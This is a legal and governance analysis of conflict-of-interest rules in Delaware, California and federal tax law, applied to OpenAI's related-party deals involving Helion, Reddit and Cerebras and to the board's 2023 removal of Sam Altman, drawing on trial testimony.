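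*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) reports that academics raised constitutional objections about the Court of Chancery's powers while the legislature was still debating the bill. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but it presumes that statutes are valid and strikes them down only in clear cases, so its ruling does not establish that one safeguard protects shareholders as well as two. Its earlier decisions had treated a controller as a threat to the independence of both directors and minority shareholders. Shareholders can refuse a bad deal but need a committee to negotiate a better one, and the committee may fear the controller.

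The bill also makes candour more important. Once a committee's approval can end a case, a shareholder who thinks the price was unfair has to challenge the approval itself, and one of the main ways to do that is to show that the directors lacked a material fact.

### California's rules for charities

Charities have no shareholders to approve a deal, and California requires more of their directors. Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code covers a charity's transactions in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. It does not apply to officers who are not on the board or to the board's decisions about directors' pay.

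A charity relying on its board's approval must satisfy four conditions together:

- The charity made the deal for its own benefit.
- The deal was fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
- A majority of the directors in office approved it beforehand, knowing the material facts about the deal and the director's interest. Interested directors' votes do not count.
- The board reasonably investigated and concluded in good faith that the charity could not get better terms with reasonable effort. Alternatively, better terms were in fact unavailable.

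In Delaware, a deal needs either disinterested approval or fairness, but a California charity needs both. The California vote can also be harder to win. On a board of nine with three interested directors, four of the other six could approve a deal under Delaware's section 144, while California's section 5233 would require five. In California, a committee can act first only if waiting for the full board is impracticable, and the board must then ratify the decision at its next meeting. The charity can avoid these conditions by getting approval from the attorney general or a court, before or after the deal.

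If a deal fails the test, a court can order the interested director to hand over profits, return property or pay damages. It can add punitive damages for fraud or malice. Only certain parties can sue: the attorney general, the charity, its members on its behalf, its directors, its officers and anyone the attorney general permits. The attorney general must be a party to any case the others bring. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, could not pursue a self-dealing complaint against OpenAI because neither was then involved in the organisation, as Fortune (2025) reported.

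The limitation period, or deadline for filing a claim, also depends on disclosure. If the charity sends the attorney general written notice of the material facts and the director's interest, the period is two years from that notice. Without such notice, it is three years from the transaction, or ten if the attorney general brings the claim. A notice that mentioned a stake but left out its size arguably would not start the two-year period.

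The law is unsettled on whether section 5233 applies to a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Foreign Corporations and the Application of California Nonprofit Laws* reports that the state's attorney general believes it does. The attorney general relies on section 6910 of the same code, which requires out-of-state corporations to follow certain California rules "except as to matters specifically otherwise provided for". One can also read that phrase as only limiting which general corporate rules apply, and not extending all of California's nonprofit law to Delaware charities.

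The law of the state of incorporation usually governs directors' duties, which favours applying Delaware law. But a California court said in 1978 that a charity should not escape the state's scrutiny "merely because the founders chose to incorporate elsewhere". The case for California law is strongest when a nonprofit does nearly all its work there.

OpenAI's position is less clear than that of most such charities because its memorandum with California applies Delaware law to its directors' duties. An interested director could therefore argue that section 5233 does not apply. The attorney general could respond that the dispute concerns charitable assets.

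### Federal tax law on excess benefits

Section 4958 of the federal tax code addresses the price of these deals. As the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8978* (2002) explains, it taxes transactions in which a public charity or social welfare organisation gives an excessive benefit to someone with substantial influence over it, whom the law calls a disqualified person. An officer can be a disqualified person without sitting on the board, and the section covers pay as well as purchases. The disqualified person must also return the excess to the organisation.

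A charity's price is presumed reasonable if a board or committee whose members have no conflict of interest approves the deal in advance, obtains and relies on suitable data about comparable deals, and documents its reasons at the time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can then challenge the price only with evidence that outweighs the charity's data. For a fixed payment, that evidence must generally concern the facts at the time the parties signed the contract, so a later fall in chip prices would not count.

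The conflict rules also cover indirect ties. They exclude anyone who works under the insider's direction or whose pay needs the insider's approval. They also exclude a member who approves benefits for an insider who has approved, or will approve, benefits for that member. Two executives therefore cannot protect each other's contracts by taking turns to recuse themselves.

A charity that skips the three steps loses the presumption and has to defend the price on the evidence, but skipping them does not make the deal improper.

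### The $200 million contract under each regime

Suppose first that the lab is an ordinary Delaware company without a controlling shareholder. The chief executive discloses the 30% stake, the expected $12 million and their own role in finding the supplier, then leaves the discussion. The other eight directors are disinterested, and five of them vote for the contract after obtaining rival bids. Section 144 protects the executive against a claim based on the conflict, even if a shareholder later finds a supplier willing to charge $180 million, unless the shareholder can show bad faith, gross negligence or a flaw in the disclosure.

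Now suppose the executive had mentioned "some shares" but left out the percentage. A reasonable director would care whether a colleague stood to make $40,000 or $12 million, so the directors' approval would probably not qualify. Without an informed shareholder vote, the executive would have to defend the deal as fair. If rivals had quoted $205 million and $210 million, the price would be easy to defend, but the omission would still count against the process. If a rival had offered equivalent chips for $180 million, the lab would have overpaid by $20 million, and a court could hold the executive liable. The other directors would have a good defence if they had relied on the disclosure in good faith.

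If the lab is instead a charity to which section 5233 applies, full disclosure and five votes are not enough to protect the contract. It should pass if the rival offers were $205 million and $210 million, provided that it served the charity's purposes and the board had looked properly for better terms. If an equivalent offer was available at $180 million, the contract would probably fail despite the executive's candour, although the same vote would have protected it in Delaware.

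If the directors were not told the size of the stake, their approval would not count, even if the price was fair, because they would not have known the material facts about the interest. A court could order the executive to give up the $12 million, though it would consider any benefit to the charity and whether the executive had acted in good faith. The charity could still ask the attorney general or a court to approve the contract afterwards.

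The tax depends on a different percentage, because Section 4958 treats a company as a disqualified person if insiders and their families together hold more than 35% of its voting power. At 30%, the supplier falls below that threshold, so the IRS would need another basis for the tax, such as a benefit that reached the executive indirectly. Overpaying could still be improper. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness Procedures* warns that excessive payments, even to outsiders, may divert charitable assets. If the executive's spouse owned another 6%, the family's 36% would make the supplier a disqualified person. If it then charged $20 million above the market price, it would owe the tax and have to return the excess.

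If the executive disclosed everything, the board would know to check for such family holdings and could follow the three steps. If the executive left out the size of the stake, the charity might still obtain the presumption, because the regulation does not expressly require the board to know the exact percentage, and independent directors with good rival bids and proper minutes could satisfy all three steps without it.

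## Outside investments of OpenAI's leaders

Altman owns no direct stake in OpenAI, so he stands to gain from its contracts mainly through his shares in other companies. The most detailed public list of those shares emerged on 12 May 2026, when Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

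Three companies made up nearly all of that value. Altman's stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant, was worth about $1.7 billion. He also held $633 million in Stripe, which makes financial software, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. The list also included the chip maker Cerebras, the workplace-software company Lattice, the drug developer Formation Bio, the device maker Humane and a company called Software Applications.

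These values are for a single date, so they do not show how much Altman owned when OpenAI signed each deal. For example, he had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, but they were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024.

Altman confirmed in court that he also has an indirect interest in OpenAI itself through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). In 2023 he had told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Molo challenged him for leaving out the indirect interest (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

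The companies on the court's list are a small part of Altman's portfolio. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports his estimate that he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies by 2024. That is too many for any director to remember, so a board in this position needs an up-to-date list and someone to check each proposed deal against it.

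### Helion

Altman was friends with Helion's founders and testified that he first invested in the company in 2015. He became its chairman that year, and in 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round, as GeekWire reported. At the trial he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of Helion. The company has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially.

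Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, also testified about a proposal to buy energy from Helion. According to Local News Matters (2026), she said the board knew that Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, and that neither voted. But she thought the deal was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology".

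Zilis has four children with Musk and has worked for three of his companies. Her evidence that the board knew about the two men's interests is therefore more credible than it would be from an ally of Altman, but her criticism of the deal should be treated with more caution. She left the board in 2023, before OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, so she could not testify about what later directors knew. It is also unclear from the published account of her testimony whether the board knew how much of Helion the two men owned.

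The 2024 agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future. Altman said that OpenAI had never bought or received any electricity from Helion, that he was "recused from it on both sides" and that he did not sign the agreement. The published accounts do not identify who approved the agreement for OpenAI.

Molo asked what the recusal had meant in practice, and Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This leaves out the earlier stages of a deal, such as suggesting a supplier and persuading colleagues to take it seriously, as Altman had done in 2022. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, and for years he did that work while chairing the board of an energy company.

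Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, when OpenAI and Helion were exploring a larger deal. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* quotes his post saying that he would keep a financial interest and "still be recused from negotiations". He had also left the board of Oklo, a nuclear reactor startup he chaired, in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. After leaving Helion's board, Altman no longer owed duties to both sides of a deal, but he still stood to gain if Helion did well.

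Reuters, citing Axios, reported talks about the larger deal, which would initially give OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output, equivalent to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of the total, Helion would need to produce 40 gigawatts by 2030, and it was still building its first commercial plant. Altman testified that he knew about a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details.

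Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) describes that agreement as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 and says Helion used it to attract other investors. The agreement can therefore benefit Helion's shareholders even if OpenAI never buys any power.

### The proposed investment in Helion

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also asked OpenAI to invest in Helion. This was newspaper reporting, not sworn testimony, and the outlets that repeated it did not independently confirm it. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its technical commitments, according to the summary in Business Today (2026). It was expected to raise $1 billion, about half of it from OpenAI, at a valuation of around $35 billion.

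A letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes the Journal's report that the proposal "unnerved" some OpenAI employees. They reportedly stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

Helion's previous funding round, in January 2025, valued it at $5.4 billion. The table shows what Altman's holding would be worth at that price, at the proposed price and at the price investors paid in June 2026. It uses both the "roughly one-third" that he confirmed and the 30.6% implied by GeekWire's more precise figure of $1.65 billion. It does not account for dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares.

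| Valuation of Helion | One-third stake | 30.6% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025) | $1.8 billion | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026) | $5.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $35 billion (reported proposal) | $11.7 billion | $10.7 billion |

OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion at the proposed $35 billion valuation. The same deal would have raised the paper value of a one-third stake by $9.9 billion, nearly 20 times OpenAI's investment. Dilution would have made little difference. If the $35 billion included $1 billion of new investment, a one-third stake would have shrunk to 32.4% and been worth $11.3 billion.

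Altman could not easily have turned such a gain into cash. A private company's valuation is based on the price a few investors pay for a small number of shares, and someone who owns a third of the company might not find buyers at that price. A higher valuation can still be useful before any sale, because banks lend against shares. Altman has used a credit line from JPMorgan Chase to buy more stakes in startups, according to the Journal's 2024 article.

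OpenAI turned down the investment, according to Shopifreaks, and Longport's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* describes widespread resistance to the idea. In June 2026, Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026), which does not name OpenAI among the investors. The round had grown to $500 million by September, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026).

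Altman's stake was worth at least $4.1 billion after the June round, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the Journal's figures. That is less than a third of $15.5 billion, so either his percentage had fallen or the estimate left out some of his shares.

At the June price, $500 million bought about 3.2% of Helion, more than twice the stake OpenAI would have received. This suggests the $35 billion valuation was too high, although a commitment from OpenAI might have made Helion more valuable. Thrive was also not a complete outsider, since it is a major investor in OpenAI.

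Longport's summary of the Journal's reporting describes another possible conflict of interest. Altman reportedly sought support for Helion from the Japanese group SoftBank while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's directors would have wanted to know about this even though OpenAI was not a party to the Helion financing, because an executive might negotiate less hard with an investor who is also helping a company he part-owns. In the Haley case, shareholders made a similar complaint about pay talks during a merger. It is not known whether the Helion request affected SoftBank's terms with OpenAI.

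### Reddit

Altman was still a large Reddit shareholder in May 2024, when OpenAI and Reddit agreed on a content partnership, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. He took part in the negotiations himself, so his role was more direct than in the Helion agreement of the same year. Molo accused him of leading the negotiations despite an "obvious conflict".

Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that other people were in the room with him and that "we decided that the board would approve any final terms". He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

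Someone who negotiates the terms is still taking part in the decision. By Altman's account, he negotiated under the board's supervision while he had a conflict of interest. That can be sensible if the executive knows the dispute better than anyone else and the directors understand the risk. If the board did discuss his shareholding and ask him to continue, he was open about the interest, and the directors share responsibility for the decision.

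Approving the final terms does not remove the risk, however. The directors could see the price Altman brought back, but not the lower price another negotiator might have obtained. OpenAI was the buyer, so any overpayment went to a company in which he owned shares. The effect on Reddit's share price could have mattered more to him than the fee. A 5% rise would add $30 million to a $600 million holding. To judge whether OpenAI paid too much, the board would have needed to know what other AI companies were paying for similar data.

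### Cerebras

In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of chips from Cerebras, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026). Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of that month. The Information (2026) reported that the company's shares surged when they began trading on 14 May 2026, two days after Altman testified at the trial. Wallstreetcn says the value of his stake rose more than sixfold in about half a year, which would put it above $19 million.

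Even at $19 million, Altman's Cerebras stake is less than 1% of the value of the holdings on the court's list. He should still have disclosed it, but a reasonable director would worry far less about Cerebras than about Helion, despite the size of the chip contract. OpenAI may have gained from the relationship too, since The Information named it in a headline as one of the winners of the Cerebras listing.

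Brockman owned shares in Cerebras too. The chip deal raised the company's valuation to $23 billion, and when Molo asked whether it had made Brockman's shares more valuable, he conceded that it might have. The reports of his testimony do not give the size of his stake.

Emails made public in the Musk litigation show that OpenAI's leaders discussed buying Cerebras in 2017. Altman has been an investor in Cerebras for nearly a decade, according to Wallstreetcn, so he may already have owned shares by then. An acquisition could have paid Cerebras's shareholders directly, so anyone at OpenAI who held shares should have told the board before the talks went any further.

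Published accounts of the trial do not establish whether Altman or Brockman disclosed a stake at the time. Lopatto and Lawler report that OpenAI's lawyers tried to introduce evidence about Brockman's Cerebras investment and Musk's team apparently objected. OpenAI presumably expected the evidence to help Brockman, but that reveals little about what it contained.

### Brockman's stake and his ties to Altman

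Brockman's stake in OpenAI is much larger than his known outside holdings. It is worth nearly $30 billion, and he testified that he had invested none of his own money in the company (Newsday, 2026). The stake makes him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

Brockman's large stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to want good terms from its suppliers, because he loses money as a shareholder if OpenAI overpays for chips or electricity. Altman has no direct stake and would bear little of that loss, while his shares in the supplier could rise. His lack of equity in OpenAI therefore makes his outside investments more of a concern.

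Brockman's financial disclosures listed Cerebras, Stripe, Helion and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four have deals with OpenAI. He also holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*. Altman gave him the share in 2017, and The American Bazaar values it at $10 million.

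Such ties matter because when one director recuses himself, the others still decide. If Altman withdrew from a vote on Helion but Brockman stayed, the board would still include someone with shares in Helion and a financial connection to Altman. According to Zilis, the board avoided this by having both men recuse themselves.

An interest held through a fund is harder to spot than shares owned directly. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, and that he invests in Stoke through his family office. If Brockman's percentage includes that investment, he would profit from a Stoke deal without owning Stoke shares himself. If a director asked him only whether he had bought Stoke shares, he could truthfully say no, and the director would miss the interest.

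Musk's lawyers also made a broader argument about the 2017 gift. They said financial incentives may have compromised Brockman's independence and led him to support Altman, who was behind OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. The founders were debating that change in the same year. OpenAI was still a pure charity and had no shares to give Brockman, so $10 million could have mattered a great deal to him. That sum is now about 0.03% of the value of his OpenAI stake and would be unlikely to sway him by itself.

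Other evidence from 2017 suggests that Brockman was willing to confront Altman. During the negotiations that September, he and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgement, and asked whether building artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation. Musk's lawyers used the message at trial to attack Altman, but it also weakens their claim that Brockman was financially beholden to Altman. A director can still argue with a colleague and have too close a financial tie to vote on that colleague's deals.

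### Recusal and the audit committee

Altman says he disclosed his conflicts fully and recused himself where appropriate. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he testified that he stays out of related-party transactions (deals between OpenAI and an insider or an insider's company) and leaves them to the boards involved. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI.

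Some of the evidence supports Altman. Zilis had little reason to help him, yet she confirmed that the board knew about his Helion interests. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion suggests that people at the company could say no to him. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft signed its own contract with Helion in 2023, so his interest in fusion was not purely personal. If he had been barred from ever suggesting a company he had invested in, OpenAI would have missed some useful introductions.

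Critics object that Altman vouched for a company he part-owned and then described himself as recused. Employees who work on such a deal know that he runs OpenAI and can affect their careers. The staff who avoided the Slack channel were reportedly worried about a lawsuit, but their silence meant that anyone relying on the channel would have seen fewer objections.

The critics are right that withdrawing only from the final decision is a weak form of recusal, especially when the executive owns a third of the other company. This does not prove that OpenAI overpaid in any of these deals or that Altman broke a duty. Under Delaware's rules on conflicted deals, much depends on whether the disinterested directors knew how large his stake was and what part he played in starting each deal.

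After Altman returned as chief executive in 2023, OpenAI's board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including him. The House Oversight Committee, citing the Journal, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company did not disclose the details. It also asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee's work. OpenAI's confidential stock-market filing may describe deals with insiders.

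The public record therefore does not show what the audit committee knew about Helion. Its members may have seen Altman's exact percentage and a calculation of how much he would gain from a $35 billion valuation, or they may have seen only the company's name on a list of his investments. The record also does not show whether they reviewed the proposal before staff began working on it or asked about Brockman's share of the family fund. Altman's testimony that his conflicts were "fully disclosed" does not settle these points, but the committee's minutes and the papers its members received might.

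## The 2023 removal of Sam Altman: what directors said they were not told

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him as a director and took the chairmanship from Brockman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job.

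That wording covers both lies and omissions, and the directors gave no example of either. They did not name a meeting, a document or even a subject, so outsiders could not judge whether Altman had kept material facts from the board.

The board had six members. Besides Altman and Brockman, they were Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Together, these four could outvote Altman and Brockman.

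More detail emerged over the next two and a half years, much of it through Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026 jurors heard sworn testimony from Sutskever in person and, by video deposition, from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board had made interim chief executive. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". According to Local News Matters, McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

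Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who portrayed him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien). The published accounts of his testimony include a general denial but not a response to each incident, so it is unclear which events he disputes and which he would explain differently.

### ChatGPT's launch

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, not from OpenAI's leaders (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Zilis, also a director at the time, supported this under oath. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying that "the entire board raised concern" about a launch "without any board communication". Her ties to Musk call for some caution, but Toner, who has no such ties, gave the same account.

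The directors' claim that they were not told about ChatGPT's launch in advance is hard to document. The best evidence would be a complete set of board papers from late 2022 that never mentions the launch, together with the directors' messages from the day they found out. Altman could refute the claim with one email showing that he told them beforehand. Reports of the trial mention no such email, but they cover only part of the evidence.

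The directors are probably right that nobody told them about the ChatGPT launch beforehand, but it is less clear that the launch was a material fact at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and a director might reasonably have regarded it as a minor product test until millions of people signed up. But a board responsible for the safe release of AI would probably want to know before the company released a chatbot to the public. Altman had no obvious personal stake in keeping quiet, so his silence would breach only the broader version of the duty of candour.

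Toner also testified, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things." This supports her description of a pattern, but it also means the directors knew about the problem for nearly a year before they acted. An executive's lawyer could argue that they had come to accept it.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The fund invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside partners. Axios had reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned the fund, although its name suggests that OpenAI did.

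OpenAI replied that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. He gave up control of the fund in March 2024, four months after the board dismissed him.

Official filings therefore support Toner's account of the ownership, but they cannot show what Altman told the directors. McCauley's testimony gives Toner some general support. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that directors were concerned that Altman did not disclose potential conflicts of interest.

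If OpenAI's account is correct, Altman did not stand to profit from the fund itself. His legal control of it could still matter to a reasonable director, because the person who controls a fund can influence which startups receive its money, and Altman had invested in hundreds of startups. The board minutes from 2021, when OpenAI launched the fund, might show whether the directors approved the arrangement or knew only that the fund existed.

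### Safety reviews of new models

Murati testified that before the release of a new model, which the New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department, then under Jason Kwon, considered a review by the deployment safety board unnecessary. The deployment safety board was OpenAI's internal panel for reviewing models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had checked with Kwon and heard a different account.

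This allegation is unusually easy to test because it concerns one statement, and Kwon could confirm or deny it. It can also be checked against Murati's screenshots about the episode, which Sutskever included in his memo to the board. But Altman might have innocently confused one release with another, or Kwon might have given an ambiguous opinion that Altman and Murati understood differently.

Altman was also speaking to Murati, not to the board. Misleading a subordinate about a safety review is serious, but it breaches the duty of candour to the board only if the directors were misled too. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. A false statement of that kind would clearly breach the duty. However, Toner was not under oath, and her claim cannot be checked without knowing what Altman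 said and when.

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits are run. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model proved safe. His testimony supports the view that safety facts are material to a board like OpenAI's. But Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answers are not evidence that the incident happened. Schizer estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000.

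### What Altman told directors about one another

In October 2023 Toner published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley knows what she wanted, but unless she was present, she would need the other director's account to establish exactly what Altman said. Published accounts of her testimony mention no message or recording of the conversation.

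Altman was not alone in thinking that Toner might have to leave. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". He recalled that Toner's article praised Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Altman was therefore entitled to raise the subject, but McCauley complains that he invented a colleague's support.

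If she is right, this is the clearest breach among the four allegations. Toner was one of three independent directors on a board of six, and removing her would have left two on a board of five. Altman had a personal interest in who sat on the board, which could dismiss him. A director deciding whether Toner should go would also want to know how many colleagues agreed.

### Sutskever's 52-page memo

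By autumn 2023 Sutskever was discussing Altman's conduct with the three independent directors. He testified that one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and that the directors wanted him to collect supporting material. He wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told the lawyers he had thought dismissing Altman was appropriate. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

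Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, but a copy survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit.

A board has good reason to begin such an inquiry in secret, since a chief executive can pressure employees who are witnesses. But it can still hear from the chief executive after collecting the evidence and before voting. OpenAI's directors did not, so Altman had no chance to correct any mistakes in the memo.

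Sutskever said most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him for the basis of several of the memo's claims.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented the legal department's view of a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, a colleague | Did not ask Lightcap |
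| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | Partly his own experience | Knew directly what Altman had told him |

Sutskever said he "fully believed" Murati and that checking with the others had not occurred to him. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether they had followed up. He also admitted that he had only thought he knew, from second-hand accounts, whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review and whether Altman wanted it to.

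Some of the memo's complaints were not about honesty. For example, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. Indecision like this can damage a company, but it does not deprive the board of information.

Eddy's questions showed that the memo was a poor substitute for an investigation, but not that its claims were false. Screenshots are better evidence than memories because they record what people wrote at the time, although someone still chose which ones to include. Murati later gave first-hand testimony about the safety review. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of that episode, he said no, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

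The more difficult problem is that the directors' evidence was not independent. Jurors heard Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all describe Altman as dishonest. For any incident the directors knew only from the memo, all three accounts may come from Murati. If she misunderstood a conversation, the others would have repeated her mistake without knowing it.

Sutskever also wanted Altman gone before the directors asked him for evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting material. His deposition testimony was narrower. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it because it was not feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after a series of departures.

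### Sutskever's reversal and the staff letter

On 20 November, three days after the dismissal, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reports that he also threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He and other employees had signed a letter calling for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it.

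At the trial, Sutskever said he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. He did not say that he had come to believe Altman. In his deposition, he recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever disagreed. His reversal is therefore evidence that he thought the dismissal was a mistake, but it is little evidence of whether the memo was accurate.

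His testimony is somewhat more credible because evidence that damaged OpenAI's chief executive could have cost him money. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had said earlier that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competing startup, Safe Superintelligence, which might benefit if OpenAI were weakened.

The staff letter shows that the directors had badly misjudged how employees would react, and it made their decision almost impossible to sustain. But it is weak evidence of Altman's candour, because most of the people who signed it had never attended a board meeting. Sutskever also testified that, before the memo went to the board, he had shown it to nobody at OpenAI except probably Murati.

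Employees also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to Altman's honesty. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Many employees also held equity that could have become worthless if OpenAI collapsed. Murati signed too, even though her screenshots filled much of the memo, and testified that she had been "concerned about the company completely blowing up".

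The letter is some evidence in Altman's favour. Many of the people who signed worked closely with him, and some might have refused if they felt they could not trust him. But the board's complaint was about what he had told directors, and a chief executive who is honest with staff can still be evasive with the board.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review his dismissal and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board. The committee included Bret Taylor, the new chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever confirmed that the lawyers interviewed him,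 and said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

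Both findings can be true, because a board may either dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts or keep one. Neither finding establishes whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's November statement "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it. This means the directors acted because they thought Altman was not candid, but it is not a finding that they were right. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

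The finding about product safety can be reconciled with Murati's testimony about the safety review if the directors cared about the incident mainly because they thought Altman had lied, and did not consider the model dangerous.

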